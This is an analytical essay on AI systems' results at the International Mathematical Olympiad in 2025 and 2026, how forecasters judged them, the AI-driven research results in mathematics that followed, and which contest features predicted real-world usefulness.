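He warned that geometry problems would be poor evidence, since a language model can solve them by calculating with coordinates. Obscure knowledge could also mislead, because a model may have read a journal article that no contestant has seen. On one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), models had recognised a link to Gabriel graphs, a specialised topic, but this was not enough to solve it.

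Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems and earn bronze or silver. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, usually the two hardest. If Google released a result for AlphaProof, he gave it a 70% chance of gold and a 5% chance of an impressively creative performance.

### Two scores of 35

Google entered a language model instead. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that it read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel and combining them. Google had given it extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints about the IMO. The model was general-purpose,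 with some preparation for the contest but far less than AlphaProof had needed.

IMO coordinators, the official markers, graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. They confirmed that the proofs were complete and correct but did not examine the system that wrote them.

OpenAI ran its own test. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown describe a core team of three and a final effort of about two months. Their model reasoned for hours, running many processes in parallel. Three former IMO medallists from outside the company marked each proof, and all three had to agree. Brown recalled that about two months before the contest, a colleague had put the chance of gold below one in three.

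Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and got nothing for problem 6, for a total of 35 points. OpenAI's model used a great deal of computing on problem 6 and then replied that it had no answer, which Hsu considered better than inventing a solution. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025), the psychologist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis counted 45 contestants who also scored 35.

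The two sets of proofs differed greatly in quality. Marcus and Davis found that Google's model gave a classical geometric proof for problem 2, while OpenAI's turned the problem into more than 300 lines of algebra. Both proofs were valid and earned full marks, because the IMO does not grade elegance.

### What the difficulty ratings showed

After the contest, Epoch AI published Burnham's verdict, which relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. On Chen's scale, an easy IMO problem might rate 5, a hard one 40 and a "brutal" one 50.

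| 2025 problem | Rating | Subject | Burnham's view of the AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Long algebra in place of a simple visual insight |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Ground out |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | The same direct route that people took |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | The same direct route that people took |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | The same direct route that people took |
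| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | No correct answer |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. This one had five problems rated 25 or below and one rated 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two other problems had earned a 50. The results therefore showed only that the models' limit lay somewhere between 25 and 50.

Problem 3 shows how direct the five solved problems were. Its condition had to hold for every pair of positive whole numbers, so a solver could substitute prime numbers and learn a great deal at once. Problem 6 was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that could cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The minimum is much lower than the obvious guess of 4,048, and no language model appears to have found it.

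AI could already solve problems as hard as the first five. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. MathArena, which tests models on new contests, gave the 2025 problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, and the model solved problem 3 in its best of four attempts. Burnham concluded that the gold medals were weak evidence of whether models could solve harder problems.

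He did see a gain in reliability. Each company's model submitted one proof per problem, and all five were complete. The chance of this falls quickly if a model is only fairly good at each problem. With independent problems and the same chance of success on each, the probability of solving all five is

0.60⁵ ≈ 8%, 0.87⁵ ≈ 50% and 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

A model that solved such problems 60% of the time would probably have missed gold. Reliability was also harder to achieve than for AlphaProof, because no program could check these proofs as the models wrote them. However, both systems explored many possibilities before choosing what to submit, so the gain came from the whole system, including its extra computing, rather than from a single line of reasoning.

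### How Burnham's forecasts did

Two language models solved problem 3, so the event that Burnham had given a 5% chance did happen as he had worded it. But he had meant the forecast to be about hard problems, and problem 3 was only of medium difficulty. Chen, who helped to mark it, wrote on his blog (vEnhance (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*) that he started the problem at about 5am and had solved it by 6am. He normally felt lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours, so he realised then that the medal thresholds would be high.

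This excuse is stronger than most explanations after a failed forecast, because Chen's judgement did not depend on how the AI systems had done. The human results also supported it, since gold required 35 points. Burnham could still have avoided needing the excuse by naming a minimum difficulty rating instead of a problem number. He judged that his other condition, a creative solution, was not met.

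A language model solved at least three problems, as he predicted, but it won gold rather than the bronze or silver he expected. Google released no AlphaProof result, so his two forecasts about AlphaProof cannot be scored. The start-up Harmonic, whose system also wrote formal proofs, solved the same five problems. That was close to what he had expected from AlphaProof, a gold medal that would be uninformative.

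Burnham's "We didn't learn much" is fair about difficulty, but it understates the result by his own earlier standard. He had written that a gold for a language model would show improvement at proofs, and in the spring the best public models could solve only two of the six USAMO problems. The most useful evidence in the result was that a general-purpose model had learned to write proofs reliably, which had previously required a specialised system and a proof checker.

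### Full marks in 2026

The first perfect scores came from two Chinese companies. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that the social media company Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, scored 42 with dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family. Huawei announced the same score for its Celia system.

According to The Standard, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules banned human intervention and that the organisers marked its solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42.

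Others tested AI systems on the problems privately. The investor Deedy Das said that four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, had all scored 42. A test by Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, gave lower scores for two of them. In Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 35. AI models marked the proofs, and Cline kept each system's best score on each problem from several attempts. These scores are more generous than official ones because a student has to decide which attempt to hand in.

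Cline's result, a gold-medal score for 12 cents, is especially fragile. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, but it solved only three problems completely, for 21 points. AI markers awarded the other nine points as partial credit. An American contestant with 21 points won bronze, according to the official scoreboard (IMO, 2026). The 12 cents also covers only the best run, not the earlier attempts.

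Even so, the perfect scores in 2026 add to the evidence from 2025, when the models missed the only hard problem. This time several systems solved every problem, including 3 and 6, and the median contestant scored zero on both of those. The gold threshold fell to 29, so the contest was also harder for good contestants than in 2025. Two of the six members of the American team scored 42, and the team earned 27 of a possible 42 points on problem 3 and 30 on problem 6. Both problems were therefore hard, but the human scores do not show whether either was as hard as the 2025 tiling problem.

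A score of 42 also cannot show whether a model was creative, which was Burnham's main question. A model that solves all six problems by laborious, routine methods gets the same marks as one that finds six new ideas. Burnham had said that judging creativity would require reading the proofs.

The perfect scores were weaker evidence about mathematics in general than a perfect score in 2024 would have been. By July 2026 a strong result was likely whether or not the models could do research, so the likelihood ratio was not far above 1. Models had also begun to solve open research problems by then, which was better evidence. The number of successful systems and their low cost are more informative about how widely the ability had spread. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run cost $3.23, and its developer had not built it specially for the contest.

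Cline then predicted that language models running on phones would solve the 2027 IMO problems. The prediction has a clear deadline and is still unresolved.

### What people made of the gold medals

OpenAI's researchers made the most interesting claim in 2025 about what an Olympiad result signalled, because it concerned their methods more than their score. Reinforcement learning had worked best on tasks where a program could check the answer. Wei said his team had made progress on tasks that are hard to verify, and Brown said OpenAI was already using the same techniques in other systems or planned to. Their colleague Sébastien Bubeck said the result might come to look like a "moon-landing moment" for AI.

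Several critics dismissed the results because of the test conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao, who won an IMO gold medal as a child, warned against comparing AI systems with students, or with one another, when the companies chose their own methods. He imagined a team of six students who could work together, hand in only their best answer to each problem, or quietly withdraw if they did badly. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), the mathematician Emily Riehl made a similar objection to models that generate many solutions and choose the best.

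SpaceDaily's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, calling Google's solutions "astonishing in many respects". He also cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved.

These objections are good reasons not to rank the models among the students, but they matter less for judging what AI could do. Both companies published their proofs, which anyone with the training could check, and a company that used a thousand parallel attempts could do the same on a research problem. Tao's point about silent withdrawal is more serious for forecasting, because a record of only announced successes will make progress look smoother and faster than it was.

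Other critics accepted the score but doubted it would carry over to research. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, recalled that when he arrived at Cambridge with his own IMO gold medal, he was "in no position to help" the research mathematicians there. Riehl added that a research problem can take nine years instead of nine hours. She had also found that chatbots' arguments tended to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong on topics at the frontier of research.

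Buzzard's comparison supports both sides. A new gold medallist cannot do research, but Buzzard later became a research mathematician, and medallists are far more likely than other students to do so. The comparison described the 2025 models well but did not indicate how long the gap between winning medals and doing research would last. Wei estimated that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours, while the IMO allows an average of an hour and a half per problem. He thought the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions, were "still very far away".

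Marcus and Davis doubted that OpenAI's methods were general. They wrote that neither company had explained why its system worked, so there was little reason to assume it would work on anything else. They thought the odd, muttering style of OpenAI's proofs suggested something other than a standard language model. Their request for evidence was reasonable, but they also called it "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would produce "world-class mathematicians" within a year.

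| Claim from summer 2025 | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck: possibly a "moon-landing moment" | None | Too vague to score |
| OpenAI's team: the same methods will improve models outside mathematics | 2030, by the default window | Still open |
| Marcus and Davis: AI "world-class mathematicians" within a year are "pure fantasy" | Mid-2026 | Too strong; models were solving open problems by then |

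Success in mathematics can only partly confirm OpenAI's claim about tasks that are hard to verify. As Burnham noted, no program could check the 2025 proofs, but mathematicians have precise standards for a valid proof, and three markers could agree on every one. Experts agree much less about what makes a good business plan or essay, so those would be harder tests of the same methods.

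## Research mathematics after the gold medals

In the 16 months after the gold medals of July 2025, AI went from helping with single steps in mathematicians' proofs to proving the Riemann hypothesis. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The QMA Singularity* how GPT-5 found a key step in a proof about quantum computing. Its first answers were wrong, but he explained the errors, and within half an hour it suggested a function that worked. Aaronson thought he and his co-author could have solved the problem themselves in a week or two.

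A month later an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually searched the literature and found published solutions, which were useful to Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website about Erdős's problems and had not known about them.

In Epoch AI's early 2026 interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt still considered the IMO gold "a pretty good baseline" for the hardest problems AI could solve, though by then AI had also helped settle a few open problems.

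### Open problems from May to August 2026

People began using AI to disprove well-known conjectures that spring. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* dates the first disproof to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports two more disproofs in late July, one of them of a 153-year-old conjecture.

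All four results were disproofs, which suggested that AI might mainly be good at finding counterexamples. A broader test in June had produced mixed results, with the best model answering six or seven of ten research-level questions correctly (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of its Astra model, on problems where nobody had advanced the main result for at least a decade. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated the arguments into Lean, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per problem. He also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried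 without success.

### Navier–Stokes in September

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, *ν* measures how thick the fluid is, and *f* is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

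On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow can blow up under a smooth outside force, which the official statement of the problem allows. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, they did about 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years.

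How much people contributed is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the idea and the agents carried it out, so the result would be weaker evidence that AI can choose its own approach to a famous problem.

Early rumours had also exaggerated the result. According to Planet Musings, people were saying that OpenAI had solved the equation itself, which would have meant understanding turbulence. A proof that one specially designed flow breaks down does not help predict ordinary flows.

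In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that blow-up can happen with no outside force. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts this problem and the Riemann hypothesis as the two Millennium problems solved that year. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven, the Poincaré conjecture.

### The Unique Games Conjecture in October

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once. It had posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

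One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game has a set of variables, each of which can take one of *k* values, and rules that each link two variables. Once one variable has a value, the rule allows exactly one value for the other. If some assignment satisfies every rule, a computer can find it easily by choosing a value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture is about games where some rules must fail. It holds that for any small *ε*, if *k* is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish

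games where some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules

from

games where no assignment satisfies more than ε of them.

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With *ε* = 0.01, the task is to distinguish games that are 99% solvable from games that are at most 1% solvable.

The conjecture matters because it implies limits on how well many other problems can be solved. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

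A computer has checked the proof in Lean, but hardly anyone understood it when it appeared. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. She also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones specialists had been using.

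People chose the 4,000 problems and wrote the prompts. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt.

The October release also offers evidence on whether AI can be creative, the question Burnham had wanted the 2025 Olympiad to answer. Moshkovitz's description suggests that it could invent a new object. The mathematician Roman Sauer's reaction, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), describes a different kind of creativity. He recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Much of what good mathematicians do is reuse known techniques in unexpected places, though this depends on people having published the techniques first.

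### The Riemann hypothesis in November

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at certain trivial points and at points whose real part is 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about √*x*, ignoring smaller factors.

OpenAI's October release had included a partial result. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error to about *x*^(7/8). For primes up to 10^16, the limit is about 10^14, compared with about 10^8 under the full hypothesis.

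The full proof came 45 days later from another company. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November, with no paper. Alpöge had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Of the 2026 results described here, this one has the clearest record of a specialist and a model working together, with the specialist contributing less as the work went on.

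The proof was 17 million lines long, too many for a referee to read, but a computer could check every step. People only had to confirm that the final theorem was the right one. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof within a day. Two separate tools had matched its theorem to the standard Lean statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had already vetted, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

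People took longer to understand the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran his own checks and began a guide for human readers, with help from three companies' AI tools. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove. A shortened Lean proof of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

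Four famous examples could be a biased selection. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, rather than choosing examples. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most resolved in any one year was four.

Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is not quite its importance, and companies probably tried their models on the best-known problems. But neither point could explain a rate 16 times the old record, since human mathematicians had been trying to solve the same problems all along.

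The count also shows that the run of disproofs in the early summer was a poor guide to later AI results, most of which were not counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share in the October release (78 of 372, or 21%).

### The claims of 2025

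| Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize one in about 2054 (median) | 2054 | About 28 years early |
| Schmidt, July 2025: "world-class mathematicians" within a year | July 2026 | Roughly right; several known conjectures by then, a Millennium problem within three months |
| Wei, summer 2025: the Millennium Prize Problems are "still very far away" | None | Failed in little more than a year |

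The first row comes from a survey of over 1,000 researchers that Todd cites. Todd's own forecast, a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, was not much better. Wei's remark is the most surprising miss, because he had helped build one of the winning systems and knew more about it than any outside critic.

The sceptics who said that olympiad problems differ from research were right, and events in 2026 have added to the evidence. An olympiad ends when the markers accept a proof, but after the Unique Games proof passed its check, specialists still had to work out why the result was true and what else the proof's ideas could do. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some to follow if people came to understand them. Buzzard and Riehl did not say when AI would bridge the gap between olympiads and research, so later events refute only the people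 who took them to mean that it was decades away.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years earlier, even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed to start worrying about AI when it solved Millennium problems. He complains that many people now deny ever having doubted AI and move on to a new test.

### FrontierMath as a rival sign

Besides the medal, forecasters in 2025 could look at FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of very hard problems, many at research level, whose answers a program can check.

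| Date | Best score | Earlier forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2%, or 24% counting o3 | |
| End of 2025 | 40.7% | 40% (median in a survey) |
| September 2026 | 94% | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) |

Todd made his forecast after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, and was more optimistic than most of its members. The score passed his figure for the end of 2026 a year early. He had also predicted 97% for 2030. The survey forecast in the table, reported by Epoch AI, was almost exactly right, so people could predict the score a year ahead while progress was steady. Progress sped up in 2026. The odds of solving a typical problem had roughly doubled during 2025, from about 0.3 to 0.7, and then rose to about 16 by September 2026.

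FrontierMath was better evidence than the medal in two ways. Scores on it could still rise a long way in 2025, whereas the Olympiad had only one hard problem. It also required advanced mathematics that no school student learns, so a rising score showed that models' ability was not limited to elementary material. But the Olympiad tested whole proofs, while a FrontierMath problem needs only an answer, which a model can sometimes reach without a proof. Together, the two results gave good reason in 2025 to think that models were gaining both the knowledge and the rigour that research needs.

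Both tests used problems that had already been solved. Todd attributes his 7% partly to having expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. A gap did exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave the same model 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with $300 of computing for each. It solved two (3%), and four other AIs solved none.

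Attempts on open problems should therefore have provided the most direct evidence, but in the summer of 2026 that evidence looked weak too. Epoch AI also keeps a list of 50 unsolved problems whose proposed solutions a program could check. After the August release, a commenter on Understanding AI noted that AI had solved only three of them, mostly the less interesting ones. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared the following month. Before then, people had heard mostly about announced successes on open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", which makes a success rate impossible to calculate. OpenAI's October figures finally gave a rate of 372 out of about 4,000, or 9%, which falls to about 6% if only full solutions count.

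### A shared cause

AI's contest and research results may have improved together because they had the same causes. The likely causes are larger general-purpose models, reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, more computing power, and formal proof checkers. On this view, the medal resulted from progress in AI methods, and its value as evidence depended on how much an observer already knew about those methods.

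An invented example shows how. Suppose an observer in early 2025 thinks there is a 40% chance that the methods are improving fast. If they are, a gold medal has a 90% chance and major research results within two years have a 50% chance. If they are not, the chances are 30% and 5%. Before the contest, the probability of the research results is

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

A gold raises the probability of fast improvement from 40% to 67%, so the probability of the research results becomes

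0.67 × 50% + 0.33 × 5% ≈ 35%

But a researcher inside the company who already knows that the methods are improving fast gives the research results a 50% chance both before and after the medal, because they learn nothing new from it.

The companies' records fit this explanation. Anthropic announced no official IMO medal in 2025, yet its model produced the Riemann proof. Huawei and Xiaohongshu earned the first official perfect scores at the IMO, but neither produced any of the research results described here. OpenAI is the main company that has succeeded at both. If olympiad success itself led to research results, or were even a good predictor of which companies would produce them, more companies should have succeeded at both.

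Of the four shared causes, proof checkers are the hardest to weigh. They were essential to the Riemann proof, because nobody could have trusted it otherwise. AI had also become good at translating ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check, a change that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered in November. But only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof, so models could often find a convincing argument without one.

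The explanation has a weakness as a guide to forecasting. An observer in 2025 could have listed all four causes and still not known how much a contest-winning AI would have to improve to solve famous problems.

### Speed, cost and the number of agents

Wei's estimate that a research breakthrough takes 1,000 times as long as an IMO problem shows how far away research could reasonably have seemed. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings. At METR's rate of one doubling every seven months, which came from a different set of tasks, reaching a breakthrough would take

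10 × 7 = 70 months

or until the middle of 2031. The unit distance result came ten months after the gold medals and the Navier–Stokes proof less than 14 months after. Task length had been a fairly good guide to ordinary software work, but in mathematics it would have been wrong by about five years.

The medals also gave no indication of the cost, since neither gold-medal company had said how much computing it used. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Even the higher figure is well below what a university pays a mathematician for a year, and specialists had been unable to solve many of the problems for decades.

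The number of agents would have been just as hard to guess. After September, a forecaster might have concluded that famous problems needed thousands of agents working together, which would have kept such results rare and expensive. A month later OpenAI got hundreds of results from single agents. Leech and colleagues point out that each result used about as much computing as three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, too little for a team on the scale of the Navier–Stokes effort.

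## Contest features compared across the cases

A forecaster in 2025 could not have used an olympiad medal to predict the speed or cost of the coming research results. But some placings have been much better guides than others, and comparing the contests helps explain why. Seven of the eight results in the table prompted a claim about work outside the contest. The eighth, GPT-4's low Codeforces rating, would have led people to underestimate a useful model.

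| Case | System | New problems? | Contest conditions | Reference group | Difficulty mix | Checkable tasks in the predicted field? | Main claim | What followed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Specialised | Yes, after prepared openings | Six games at tournament speed | The world champion | One elite opponent | Few; the claim was about minds in general | Krauthammer: a sign of "the terrors to come" | Little general AI within ten years |
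| Watson, 2011 | Specialised | Yes, but with answers already written down | Fast buzzer; could stay silent | Two quiz champions | Short factual questions | Few, in medicine | IBM: medical products in 18 to 24 months | Products in about two years, with little proven benefit |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Specialised | Yes | Five games | One top professional | One elite opponent | Some, such as protein structures | Hassabis: the methods may help with climate and disease | Protein structures in four years, by a different method; other checkable problems in six |
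| OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, 2019 | Specialised | Yes | Fewer characters (OpenAI); human-like speed and view (DeepMind) | World champions; ranked players | Strong opponents | Few, in the physical world | OpenAI: such systems should be useful outside games | An unreliable robot hand within months; the algorithm helped train language models in three years |
| GPT-4 on Codeforces, 2023 | General-purpose | Uncertain | Replayed contests | Codeforces users | Easy to extremely hard | Many, in programming | None; the rating suggested little ability | Programmers were already using it |
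| o3 on Codeforces, 2024 | General-purpose, plus a ranking method | Yes | Replayed contests; ten submissions chosen from 1,162 | Codeforces users | Easy to extremely hard | Many, in programming | OpenAI: "many new use cases" | Large rewrites, by another company's model, in 19 months |
| IMO gold, 2025 | General-purpose | Yes | Students' time limit; computing power undisclosed | Nationally selected students | Five moderate problems, one very hard | Many, in mathematics | Schmidt: "world-class mathematicians" within a year | A known conjecture in ten months, a Millennium problem in 14 |
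| ICPC, 2025 | General-purpose | Yes | Students' time limit; computing power undisclosed | 139 university teams | One problem that no team solved | Many, in programming | Google: "immediate, practical consequences" for software | Large rewrites, by another company's model, in ten months |

In the last four cases, the same system or a similar one was doing useful work in the predicted field within two years. In the first four, none was. (Watson's medical products arrived roughly on time, but nobody showed that patients did better because of them.)

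### Which features hold up

The first four systems were all specialised and the last four were all general-purpose, so the type of system sorts the cases perfectly. There is good reason to expect this, because people can give a general-purpose model other work the day after the contest, while the builders of Deep Blue or AlphaGo had to make most of a new system first.

GPT-4 is the awkward case, because someone who knew only that it was a general-purpose model that could write code would have judged its usefulness better than someone who also knew its rating. The type of system helped show whether transfer was possible, but the placing added nothing useful. A general-purpose model can also be much worse at one contest than at another. For example, o3 was much worse at chess than at mathematics, so a test of either ability would have given a wrong impression of the other.

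Whether the predicted field has checkable tasks sorts the cases almost as well. When tasks are checkable, developers can train a model on millions of attempts that a program marks, and users can trust a result without following every step. This reasoning resembles Karpathy's list of what made Go convenient, but it concerns the field instead of the contest. METR's first developer trial fits the pattern badly, because programming is full of checkable tasks, yet experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI in the months after o3's rating. In this case, checkable tasks made progress likely but not immediate. AlphaGo is a different kind of exception. Laboratories could check predicted protein structures, but DeepMind's successful method for predicting them owed little to Go.

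New problems prevent a system from succeeding by memory, but solving them doesn't show that it can do other kinds of task. Deep Blue and AlphaGo faced new positions in almost every game, but these were all still chess or Go positions. Results on new problems can also make AI's prospects look worse than they are. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) was right about that June's test of unseen research-level problems, but OpenAI's ten solutions to long-open problems followed seven weeks later.

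Strict contest conditions have been a poor predictor of whether an AI's skills transfer beyond the contest. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act and how much it could see at once, to make its games more like a person's, but the system did little outside StarCraft. Neither of the companies whose systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025 disclosed how much computing power it used, yet research results followed within a year. Strict conditions are useful mainly for comparing a machine's score with a student's.

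A good mix of difficulties helps to locate the limit of a system's ability. The 2025 olympiad's problems were too lopsided to do this well, but the results that followed were the most impressive of all eight cases. Codeforces has problems at every level, yet people still drew the wrong conclusions about GPT-4 from its ratings. A strong reference group doesn't guarantee good evidence either. Deep Blue beat the best chess player alive, and that win was poor evidence about anything except chess.

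That leaves two features, a general-purpose system and a predicted field with many checkable tasks.

### How little eight cases can prove

Someone who picked four of the eight cases at random would pick exactly the four general-purpose ones once in 70 tries, because there are

8! / (4! × 4!) = 70

ways to choose four cases from eight. This would be fairly strong evidence if the cases were independent and somebody had chosen the feature before knowing the outcomes. Neither is true. The o3 and ICPC rows share an outcome, the rewrites of 2026. The last four systems came from only two companies, and the three latest used closely related training methods, so a common cause may explain both their placings and what followed.

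The date sorts the cases just as well, because the first four are from before 2020 and the last four are from after 2022. The amount of money or computing power behind each system probably would too. The two remaining features also nearly always occur together. AlphaProof comes closest to separating them, since it was a specialised system but worked in mathematics, where tasks are checkable. AI produced important research mathematics within two years of AlphaProof's silver-level score, but mostly through general-purpose models. This is slight evidence that the type of system matters more.

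The cases are too few and share too many features to support a statistical conclusion. The argument that the two features matter depends on the reasons for expecting them to, and the cases show only that those reasons are consistent with what happened.

### Which people to compare with

The group of humans an AI is compared with did not separate good signals from bad ones, but it can change the apparent size of an achievement more than any other feature. In Martínez's re-analysis of GPT-4's bar exam result, for example, the same score fell from about the 90th percentile to the 62nd among first-time test-takers and the 48th among those who passed.

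The fall from 62nd to 48th has a simple cause. If a fraction *f* of a group drops out from the bottom, a score that was above a fraction *P* of the group is above

(P − f) / (1 − f)

of those who remain. A failure rate of 27% would turn 62% into 0.35/0.73, or about 48%. Every selective contest does the same thing to its contestants before they arrive.

These percentiles are all correct, but they support different claims. For a claim about legal work, the best of these comparison groups is people who passed the exam, since they can become lawyers, and the essays are closer to that work than the multiple-choice questions are. Even the right percentile would compare only exam scores, so it could not show whether GPT-4 could advise a client.

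The same problem arose three years later in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament in which people and AI systems give probabilities for future events. In spring 2026, a bot that the organizer, Metaculus, had built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet finished 33rd. That was in the top 3% compared with all 1,130 human entrants, but below the median of the 54 forecasters who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Many of the other entrants had made only a few predictions.

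### A scale for everyone alive

One way to avoid choosing among narrow groups is to use the whole human population, as Romero and colleagues proposed. They use a separate scale for each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, such as attention, metacognition and quantitative reasoning. The levels run from 0, which nearly everyone can reach, to 5 and above. If *p* is the share of the world's population who would answer a question correctly, its level is

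level = −log_B(p)

where *B*, the base, is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. With a base of ten, one person in 100,000 succeeds at level 5.

Romero and colleagues took questions from five public sources, including international school tests and a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A language model used written rubrics to judge how much of each ability a question demanded. A model also estimated how many people worldwide would answer correctly, based on the percentage of test-takers who had done so and descriptions of the test-takers and the world's population. The researchers instructed it to consider age, access to schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

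Nobody knows the true worldwide figures, so the researchers instead gave models the results of one subgroup, such as older people or one country, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for using the subgroup's results unadjusted.

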